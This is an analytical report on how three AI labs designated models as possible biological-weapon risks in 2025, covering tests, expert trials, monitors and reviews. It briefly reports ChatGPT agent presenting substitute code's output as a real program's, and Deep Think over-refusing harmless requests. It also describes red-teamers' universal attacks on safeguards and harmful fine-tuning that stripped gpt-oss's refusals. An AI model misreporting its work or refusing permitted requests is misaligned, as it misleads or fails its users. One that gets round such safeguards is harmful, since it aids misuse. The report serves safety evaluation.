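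OpenAI gave a third, more specific warning on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, while o3 remained below that level. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and could not definitively predict misuse. It still wanted protections in place early, because it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the safeguards would need "near perfection".

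### Small steps that add up

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research's web searching with the ability to operate a browser, run code and create documents. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

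OpenAI's reasoning started from its earlier models, which it again described as on the cusp of High. ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them, but OpenAI believed that recent gains could together put a model over the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself.

This avoids a problem Anthropic had noticed in its work on ASL-4, where comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual crossing of the threshold. But OpenAI does not identify where the threshold is, and its argument isn't specific to ChatGPT agent. It leaves open whether o3 should already have had the designation.

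### Four tests with expert baselines

ChatGPT agent did little better than o3 on the written tests. OpenAI tested helpful-only versions of the model and compared most of the results with scores from human experts.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Experts score about 20% | Above 20% on every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average of 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
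| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, but the highest of the models tested |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

OpenAI wrote the long-form questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. In July, OpenAI didn't explain why it compared the scores with 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a later study by OpenAI staff (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), explains that human experts score about 20%. The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini had already scored above 20% on every stage in April, when OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation. The virology questions were even less informative, since much older models passed them too.

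ProtocolQA was more useful because the models still failed it. Each question introduces a serious error into a published protocol, describes what happened in the laboratory, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. In April, a helpful-only o3 with web access had scored 43%, just above the median expert. OpenAI then did more to stop models from finding the answers online, and o3's score fell. ChatGPT agent scored highest under the stricter conditions, but below o3's originally published score. One percentage point on this test is about one question, so a model could cross the median by chance.

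The tacit-knowledge test is multiple choice. Some answers are meant to be known only to people who have tried a procedure themselves, and others require contacting researchers in the field. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so a model could not look up the answers. A person who always chose the experts' most common answer would get the consensus score of 80%. ChatGPT agent and the other models OpenAI plotted scored above most individual experts but below the consensus.

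It would be hard to explain from these four results alone why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High but not o3. The clearest signs of improvement came from people who used the model.

### What the experts found

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. In a survey, they rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

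The experts rated the model about as highly as a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions. It did less well on tasks that required it to act, such as operating biological design software, partly because of incomplete answers and technical faults. The experts thought it could do days of research in minutes.

The experts expected the greatest benefit to go to graduate students and researchers moving from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. That is only indirect evidence about High, which concerns people with basic training. They thought that someone like an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

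The consultancy Signature Science studied a different danger, the design of new biological threats. Its experts wrote scenarios and tested a version of the model without safety measures. The model could bring together published work on modifying and creating threats, but the experts found no significant help beyond existing resources in designing a new threat that was feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the conversations Critical, the level above High. These results were reassuring about Critical but had little bearing on High, which requires only help with known threats.

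### SecureBio's assessment

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They found it about as capable as o3 on tasks that gained little from searching and combining several sources, and better on tasks where this helped. SecureBio thought this gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious user.

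Running every question by hand would have taken too long, so SecureBio chose questions that could show whether the agent knew things that o3 did not. It defined hard questions as those o3 answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and used questions o3 always got right as controls. At least one human expert had answered each of them correctly.

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 control questions and failed the 15 hard ones. This was the same pattern as o3.
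- SecureBio also has two unpublished tests that follow the same method, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on general laboratory biology. It used five hard and five control questions from each. The product apparently changed while testing was under way, and the agent began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds instead of a long chain of searches and calculations. It scored below o3, but because of the change these scores are a poor guide to what it could do.
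- World-Class Biology asks for expertise that only a small number of scientists have. SecureBio selected ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

The World-Class Biology result is the figure that best supports a real improvement, but the sample was small. If the agent had been no better than o3 and had tried each question once, it would have had at most about a 5% chance of getting four or more right. SecureBio had also chosen questions on which good searching should help. The result therefore supports SecureBio's claim about combining sources, but it can't show how much better the agent was at biology in general.

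Results on longer tasks were mixed. The agent scored perfectly in nearly every run of a task that required writing code to design DNA fragments. It partly completed a computer-based exercise about acquiring a pathogen, and got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. On the last task, it could not install the biological design program it needed, so it wrote substitute code and presented the output as the program's own. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. A novice might not notice the substitution, so such a failure could be worse for them than a refusal.

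Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, spent about ten more hours red-teaming the model. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and made obscure publications easier to find. It could also cover background, experimental design and practical advice in one conversation, which they thought gave a clearer path to harm.

These findings explain the designation better than the written tests do. The system had improved on o3 mainly in finding and assembling scattered information, which tests of separate facts or isolated faults in a protocol would largely miss.

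### A controlled quiz for novices

OpenAI also ran a controlled test with people, but they used the product with its safeguards on. The test therefore measured something quite different from Anthropic's planning trial, in which participants used a version of Claude without safeguards.

Experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety first checked that the method worked. A contractor then recruited people trained in science or engineering subjects other than biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent. They then took two 60-minute quizzes, the first using search engines and other ordinary resources, and the second using ChatGPT agent as well. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating one of two known biological threats, and graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were.

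| Subject of the quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First threat | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second threat | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The group sizes suggest that most people took a quiz on one threat without the agent and a quiz on the other with it, so each row compares different people.

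OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. It set the benchmark at a Cohen's d of 0.6, which is a gap between the averages of 0.6 times the typical spread of individual scores. That is about 14 percentage points for the first threat and about 16 for the second. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than the benchmark and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, so it concluded that ChatGPT agent had not had a large effect.

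These p-values are so close to 1 that they count as evidence against a large effect, though only just for the first threat. If OpenAI had tested whether the effect was smaller than the benchmark, the p-values would have been about 0.05 and 0.01. A non-significant result in such a test does not by itself show that an effect is small, because a very small study would also produce one.

The results are easily consistent with a moderate effect. For the first threat, scores were 5.8 points higher with ChatGPT agent (95% interval about −3 to +15). For the second, they were 0.9 points lower (95% interval about −13 to +11). Practice or tiredness could also have affected the scores, because participants apparently always took the quiz with the agent second.

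OpenAI later cited the study as a safeguard test in which novices could not gain significant uplift. That is reasonable if "significant" means statistically detectable. But refusals and blocked answers may have held the scores down, so the result isn't evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability to help. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI estimated an attacker would need to spend questioning the model.

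### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI designed its protections to guard against both the novice described in its definition of High capability and an expert who uses the model to create or modify a known threat. OpenAI's advisers had raised the expert case as an additional concern.

OpenAI's first protection was to train the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical instructions on biology that could be used for good or harm. When red-teamers with relevant PhDs wrote difficult prompts, the model answered safely 88% of the time with this training alone, compared with 78% for o4-mini. OpenAI relies on a two-stage monitor of all the product's traffic to catch the rest. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer.

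OpenAI set the monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block legitimate work. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the material it should have stopped, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts, and OpenAI can ban the users or, in extreme cases, notify the police. Bans matter more if OpenAI is right that an attacker would have to come back many times to succeed.

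Before release, several groups tried to defeat these protections. Sixteen red-teamers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours on the system and found three ways to get past some, but not all, of the protections. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI could reproduce them in early versions of the product. It patched all seven, but acknowledged that people might discover others after release. It planned to respond through a bug bounty, which rewards people who report attacks, and a process for rapid repairs.

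In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called the High classification a "significant step" and said OpenAI's approach puts safety and security first. OpenAI also classified gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release, as High.

### Why gpt-oss needed an inability argument

On 5 August, 19 days after it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which it still placed below High. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that a determined attacker could train away the refusals or train the models directly for harm. Once the models were public, OpenAI could not add protections or withdraw access.

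OpenAI therefore could not defend this release with monitors and bans, as it had defended ChatGPT agent. Of the four arguments that Clymer and colleagues described, only inability suited this case. The argument also had to cover any version an attacker could make by modifying the models, so testing the released versions was not enough.

OpenAI responded by acting as the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect relevant data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The attacker would be far more skilled than a novice, but a novice could use the finished model if the attacker shared it.

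The researchers worked with gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two. They used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want, and began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained it to search the web more effectively and to answer biology questions. They included extra material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where early experiments had shown the model was furthest behind experts. OpenAI did not release the resulting model.

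### The result of the worst-case test

The harmful training considerably improved the model's scores on many of the biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues found that the trained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on all their other internal biology tests. It answered written questions well but fell short of experts on questions about faulty protocols. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

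One of these tests, TroubleshootingBench, was new. OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, and then to introduce realistic mistakes. The test has 52 protocols with three questions each. OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. Every model scored below the threshold, and o3 had the highest score.

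OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training. The company noted that the model also cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

The conclusion depends heavily on o3, the main reference point for a model below High. OpenAI itself described o3 as close to High, so a model slightly weaker than o3 is only a little below that threshold. The evidence also conflicts on how much weaker the harmfully trained model was. Wallace and colleagues reported that it performed about as well as o3 on average across four SecureBio tests, while OpenAI reported in the model card that SecureBio had found it less reliable and less thorough than o3. Both may be true, because SecureBio's full assessment also included design tasks, agent tasks and red-teaming.

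OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and the harmfully trained gpt-oss-120b as below High, even though both models scored on the same side of every expert baseline in the four tests OpenAI used for both. Both exceeded the baselines for long-form questions and virology, fell short of both baselines on ProtocolQA, and scored between the two baselines on tacit knowledge.

One reason for the difference is that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 in searching and combining sources, while gpt-oss-120b mostly did worse than o3 even after the extra training. Another is that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b under harsher conditions than it usually applies. Still, precaution had very different consequences in the two cases. OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards on ChatGPT agent and still sell it, but a High designation for gpt-oss would have required safeguards that an attacker could not remove, and OpenAI had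 none.

The test may have understated what an attacker could achieve. The researchers' training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's initial training data, and someone might add it back through further training. Wallace and colleagues doubted that this would bring quick gains, because o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way, did no better on biology than its general ability would predict. But the weights are permanently available, so attackers could also use training methods invented after August 2025.

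### Comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, though its definition of High does not require this. It first compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out during the work.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not be a significant advance, because on most tests at least one of three rival models came close to the harmfully trained version of gpt-oss. SecureBio had put that version about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web access, but it finished testing before the other two rivals appeared. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, with or without the harmful training. OpenAI had not given the rivals any harmful training, so the comparison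 probably overstates the advantage of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They also warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical even if no single release was a clear step up, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk too. The same reasoning led OpenAI to designate ChatGPT agent in July. The comparison with rival models therefore offers only limited reassurance, because each new open model raises the baseline for judging the next.

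### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems; SecureBio; and Daniel Kang, a security researcher. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had an hour to question the researchers. Between them they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

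Some of these changes affected the evidence itself. OpenAI added training data on faulty protocols, created a protocol test whose answers were not online, and replaced an outdated version of SecureBio's virology test. It also explained its assumptions about attackers with few resources and gave more detail about the experts behind its human scores.

It turned down three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to use a setup in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this in part elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
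- They recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.
- They suggested measuring how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI thought this would show little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests.

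The disagreement over ProtocolQA matters most for the conclusion, because the harmfully trained model failed mainly on faulty protocols, and this was the main reason to believe it was below High. If ProtocolQA is a poor measure of real troubleshooting, failing it is weaker evidence of safety. TroubleshootingBench partly answers this objection, because the model also failed that test, which uses procedures from real laboratories.

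METR (2025) described its review, which produced 17 recommendations, as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. These terms ruled out recommending a new trial with people or several more months of training.

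OpenAI later said it had asked for a review of the method instead of a fully independent evaluation because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and expertise to run worst-case training on this scale. SecureBio could test the resulting model, but the reviewers had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether OpenAI had pushed it as far as a capable attacker would.

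## Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In June 2025, Google DeepMind's safety argument for its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still rested on the model's limited capabilities. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) stated that the model had not reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) in any area and was therefore "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". The company had been slow to publish safety results for the model. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it was already out without a model card.

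Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accurate, detailed technical answers that could lower barriers at several stages of some routes to an attack. The model could also gather scattered procedures and fill in missing parts, which gave a low-resourced actor slightly more help than web searches would. But the company judged that the model had not crossed CBRN Uplift Level 1, because it did not "consistently or completely" help with bottlenecks, the company's name for steps that are both complex and crucial to success.

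Google DeepMind added that people could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. This suggests that the new model was only a modest advance, but it doesn't affect whether the model reached the CCL, which is defined relative to using no generative AI at all.

Outside groups reached similar conclusions about an early version of the model from May. In one exercise, specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with an assigned mission, limited resources and a deadline. They used the model to write a plan, which was graded on whether the science and logistics would work. The model gave detailed information in some scenarios, but the steps were too general to enable an attack. Another group found the model's answers on nuclear and radiological weapons accurate but not detailed enough to act on.

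### How the alert threshold works

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs to give itself time to prepare. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company expects no model to reach the CCL before the next regular round of tests. If a model reaches the alert threshold, a later one might reach the CCL before then. This approach works only if models improve gradually enough that they don't go from below the alert threshold to the CCL between rounds of tests.

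Under the version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in force that summer, the company responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and drawing up a plan. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may involve only more testing. If the available safeguards might not be sufficient, the plan may put the release or further development on hold.

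Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns help with major cyberattacks. Google DeepMind responded by testing for cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The model had not reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind wrote that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN critical capability level (CCL).

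### Why Deep Think had its own evaluation

Deep Think came out weeks later. It belongs to the Gemini 2.5 family but explores several ideas in parallel and takes longer to answer. Google DeepMind also trained it with new reinforcement learning methods to make better use of the extra time.

The framework provides for testing outside the regular schedule when a model might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Google DeepMind ran its full set of evaluations on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro it had already tested. It did not list the differences, but Deep Think's general test results show large improvements in reasoning. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it scored 60.7%,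 compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The safety tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think, whose thinking prompt and technical setup differed slightly from those of the version users received. Google DeepMind did not believe that these differences meaningfully affected its assessment.

### Two thresholds, two findings

Google DeepMind found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It did not decide whether the model had reached the CCL itself, and wrote that this required further study. For cyberattacks, it found that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

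| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift Level 1: alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| CBRN Uplift Level 1: CCL | Not reached | Undecided |
| Cyber Uplift Level 1: alert threshold | Reached | Reached |
| Cyber Uplift Level 1: CCL | Not reached | Not reached |

In its main table of results, Google DeepMind wrote only that it needed more evaluation to determine whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. Its most important statement about CBRN risk comes eleven pages later, at the start of the section on safeguards, where it wrote that "we cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL. This goes further than the alert, which by itself is only a warning about what might happen before the next tests. It means the company could no longer make the inability argument it had made for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

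At least one press account confused the two thresholds. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold and could therefore know enough to significantly help low-resourced actors develop weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind was sure that the model had reached the alert threshold. It was unsure whether the model had reached the CCL, whose definition includes significant help to low-resourced actors.

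The company's communication made such a mistake more likely. The company used "early alert threshold", "early warning" and "early warning alert threshold" for the same thing. The launch announcement, Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, did not mention CBRN weapons or the alert. It said only that the company was taking "a deeper look" at the risks of more complex abilities, and referred readers to the model card.

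The alert threshold also failed to give the advance notice it was designed to provide. Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, and when it was released Google DeepMind already could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL. If so, the alert threshold was set far enough below the CCL to give notice, but the company did not know that in August.

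### The written tests

Deep Think scored higher than the best previous Gemini model on every multiple-choice test Google DeepMind reported. The tests were the early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The company published the scores in a chart and did not discuss the size of the improvements.

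Each score was an average over 100 runs, with the answer options reordered each time. This removes most of the luck in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. The company had described Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvements as statistical, but wrote only that Deep Think's scores were higher. In any case, high scores on these tests could only make it harder to argue that Deep Think lacked the necessary knowledge.

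Google DeepMind's open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company left chemistry to its outside testers. Experts found that Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than earlier models' answers to the same prompts. In some areas, they were also more precise and more realistic in practice. But the model did not consistently or completely help with all the key bottlenecks.

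Google DeepMind had reported the same limitation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, in almost the same words. In June, it concluded from this limitation that the model was below the CCL, but in August it no longer considered the limitation enough to rule out the CCL for Deep Think.

The August position fits the definition of the CCL better, because a model can substantially increase someone's chance of success without helping at every step. Suppose an attack has three difficult steps, and a person has a 20% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all three is 0.8%. If a model raises the chance to 60% on two of the steps and doesn't help with the third, the overall chance is 7.2%, nine times as high. But if the person has no chance of completing the third step, the overall chance is zero with or without the model's help.

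The danger therefore depends on which bottlenecks remain and whether an attacker could get past them another way. Knowing only that the model does not help with all of them is not enough to assess the danger. Google DeepMind needed people who could consider whole attacks, and for Deep Think it added a round of expert red-teaming.

### The red-teaming

Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios, considering everything a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. Google DeepMind chose the scenarios using early signals from its regular tests and what it knew of the model's performance. That is a sensible way to look for danger, but the results probably show where Deep Think is most helpful rather than how it typically performs.

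In a survey, the experts estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's odds of success and how much time it would save. They concluded that it provided "substantial uplift in some parts" of the process compared with web searches.

This is close to the wording of the CCL, but the experts found that the model helped substantially with parts of an attack, while the CCL concerns the ability to cause the final harm. To judge from the experts' finding whether the model had reached the CCL, Google DeepMind would have needed to know how much the remaining obstacles reduced the benefit. That may be why it left the question open, though it did not say so.

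The experts' disagreement about an unaided attacker's chances also makes their estimates of improvement hard to combine. If one expert thinks that an unaided attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and that the model doubles the chance of success, the model adds one success per 1,000 attempts. If another expert also expects the chance to double but starts from one in ten, the model adds 100 successes per 1,000 attempts. Both would report the same relative improvement, despite very different views of the danger. Google DeepMind did not report how it dealt with this problem.

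### Interim results from outside testers

Specialist groups outside the company also tested Deep Think with their own methods. Google DeepMind did not name them. It had only interim results from them when it published the model card, and it planned further testing.

The outside groups had also tested earlier Gemini models. They had generally concluded that these models could summarise information and suggest broad strategies, but had trouble turning knowledge into complete, error-free protocols. Deep Think was better at planning and breaking down complex questions, and it gave specific technical help that someone could sometimes act on. Its answers still varied and occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would notice.

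Such mistakes hinder a novice more than a trained scientist, and the CCL's low-resourced actor could be either. The finding is therefore less reassuring for this CCL than it would be for a threshold that covered only untrained people.

### What outsiders could not check

Google DeepMind said it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of the red-teaming and the model's general capabilities. These are the hardest parts of the card's CBRN evidence for an outsider to check.

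The company did not publish the experts' estimates of success or time saved, even as averages or ranges, or separate its own experts' views from those of the external ones. It gave no figure for the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell whether Deep Think only just reached it or went well beyond it. To prevent misuse, the company withheld the details of its threat models, which describe how someone might carry out an attack. That is a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, but an average estimate of time saved would probably be of little use to an attacker without the scenario behind it.

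The same card is much more specific about cyberattacks. For example, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think solved 3 of the 13 hardest challenges in one set, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1. Readers can compare those results, but they can't make a similar comparison from a statement that uplift was substantial.

Relying on general capability is also partly reasonable, because the tests cover only some of the steps in an attack, and a model that reasons much better overall is likely to be better at the others too. But Google DeepMind did not explain which abilities it meant or how much weight it gave them, so an outsider could not apply the same reasoning to another model and expect to reach the same conclusion.

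Google DeepMind also left unclear how hard it tried to get dangerous help from the model. It ran the capability tests without the new safeguards, but did not say whether it used a helpful-only version. If Deep Think's training led it to refuse some requests, the results could understate what it could do.

These gaps matter less when a company decides to add protections than when it decides a model doesn't need them. If the experts overestimated how much Deep Think could help, the result was some unnecessary safeguards and blocked requests. If a company uses similar unpublished judgements to clear a model, a mistake could leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

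### The safety case and its review

To support the release, Google DeepMind argued in an internal safety case that the new safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company had moved from an inability argument to a control argument, at least for CBRN weapons.

The framework required a safety case for a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level. The company first had to develop safeguards against the dangerous ability and test how well they held up, taking account of how likely misuse was and how bad the consequences would be. An internal governance body then had to find the safety case adequate before general release. After release, the company was to update the safety case as it learned from further red-teaming and changed its view of the threats.

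The framework had no procedure for cases where the company could not tell whether a model had reached a CCL. Google DeepMind followed the procedure for a model that had reached one. In practice, this was a precautionary designation, although the company had no formal name for that status at the time.

The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed the safety case before the launch. Under the framework, it is one of three company bodies that can approve response plans. The council also makes release decisions, so it had the authority to release the model whose safety case it reviewed.

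An advantage of combining the two roles is that a council can stop the release if it finds the argument inadequate. But Google DeepMind did not publish the safety case or describe any outside review of it. It defines a safety case as an "assessable argument", but only people with access to the internal document could assess this one.

### The safeguards

Google DeepMind designed its safeguards around the bottlenecks in making a CBRN weapon. Making one takes a long time, and the company reasoned that an attacker would need many conversations with the model to make substantial progress, which gives the company more chances to detect the attempt.

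The first protections, in the model and the system around it, are meant to stop Deep Think from giving answers that would materially help with an attack. Automated monitoring later reviews usage and flags possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, examine the flagged conversations. The company can disable accounts in the worst cases. Its red teams keep looking for ways around the protections.

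At launch, only Google AI Ultra subscribers could use Deep Think in the Gemini app, with a fixed number of prompts a day. Google DeepMind counted such limits as part of its defence because they slow down anyone who needs to ask many questions.

Google DeepMind published no figures on how often these safeguards catch dangerous requests or how often the red teams defeated them, so readers cannot tell how well the safeguards worked. The company reported that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not connect this to the CBRN protections.

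Google DeepMind wrote that its security against theft was already in line with level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is the level the framework recommends for CBRN Uplift Level 1. The company therefore did not need to raise its security for Deep Think, even if the model had reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind justifies this fairly modest level in the framework by arguing that the low-resourced actors the CCL is about are unlikely to be able to steal a model themselves. This argument does not cover a more capable group stealing the model and leaking it, after which a low-resourced actor could use it without the company's monitoring or limits. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that such a leak could be "highly damaging".

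The claim to meet level 2 is also difficult to verify. Google uses RAND's levels to refer to the general principles behind them, not the specific measures that RAND lists as benchmarks, arguing that security is changing too quickly to fix the measures in advance. This gives the company room to improve its defences, but it leaves outsiders without a list to check them against.

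## How the three designations compare and what became of them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took much the same step in the summer of 2025, but gave different reasons and left themselves different ways to revisit it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and release date | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 |
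| Status claimed | Could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Treated as High, without "definitive evidence" | Alert threshold reached; "cannot rule out" the CCL |
| Evidence the company stressed | Virology tasks, red-teaming, tool use, clear superiority to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Small gains over models already "on the cusp" | Expert red-teaming and general capabilities |
| Outside organisations named in the capability tests | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science, Faculty, US and UK government institutes | SecureBio, Signature Science, Gryphon Scientific | None |
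| Protections against misuse | Classifiers that block answers, later monitoring, rewards for reporting weaknesses | Refusal training, two-stage monitor, account bans | Blocked answers, usage monitoring, account bans, prompt limits |
| Security required | ASL-3 standard, aimed at most non-state attackers | High standard in the Preparedness Framework | RAND level 2, already in place |
| Route to a final answer | More testing, with a possible return to ASL-2 | None stated | Further evaluation |

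The companies differed most in how they expected to resolve their uncertainty about uplift. Anthropic left open a return to ASL-2, but that would have required the kind of evidence ruling out uplift that it had just failed to find. OpenAI's reasoning left less room for a reversal. If small gains can together push a model over the threshold, the same designation applies even more clearly to any later model slightly better than ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind had two thresholds instead of one, so it could state firmly that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold while promising to study further whether it had reached the CCL.

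The three companies' agreement is weaker evidence of danger than three independent findings would be. All three used SecureBio's virology questions, and SecureBio and Signature Science worked on the tests of both Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their decisions after Anthropic had announced its own. The companies could have reached the same conclusion because of a flaw in a shared test, or because they did not want to look less careful than a competitor.

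### Acting before the answer is known

A developer that waits for proof of danger keeps selling its model with ordinary safeguards. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, how much harm it could do and what better safeguards would cost. The calculation below uses invented numbers and covers six months of further testing.

- The stronger safeguards cost $20 million, including business lost when they block legitimate requests.
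- If the model is above the threshold, releasing it with ordinary safeguards adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss is $500 million.
- The stronger safeguards prevent 80% of that loss, or $400 million.

| Chance that the model is above the threshold (invented) | Expected cost with ordinary safeguards | Expected cost with stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
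| 2% | $10 million | $22 million |
| 5% | $25 million | $25 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $50 million |

The safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a $400 million loss, so the two options cost the same when the chance is 5% ($20 million ÷ $400 million). A developer that put the chance at 30% would think its model was probably harmless, but adding the safeguards would still save it $100 million on average.

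The result depends heavily on the chance of an attack. If a dangerous model added a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one, the safeguards would prevent $4 million of expected loss and would not be worth $20 million, even if the developer were certain that the model was above the threshold. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called estimates of harm from its own attack scenarios "highly uncertain" because historical data is so scarce.

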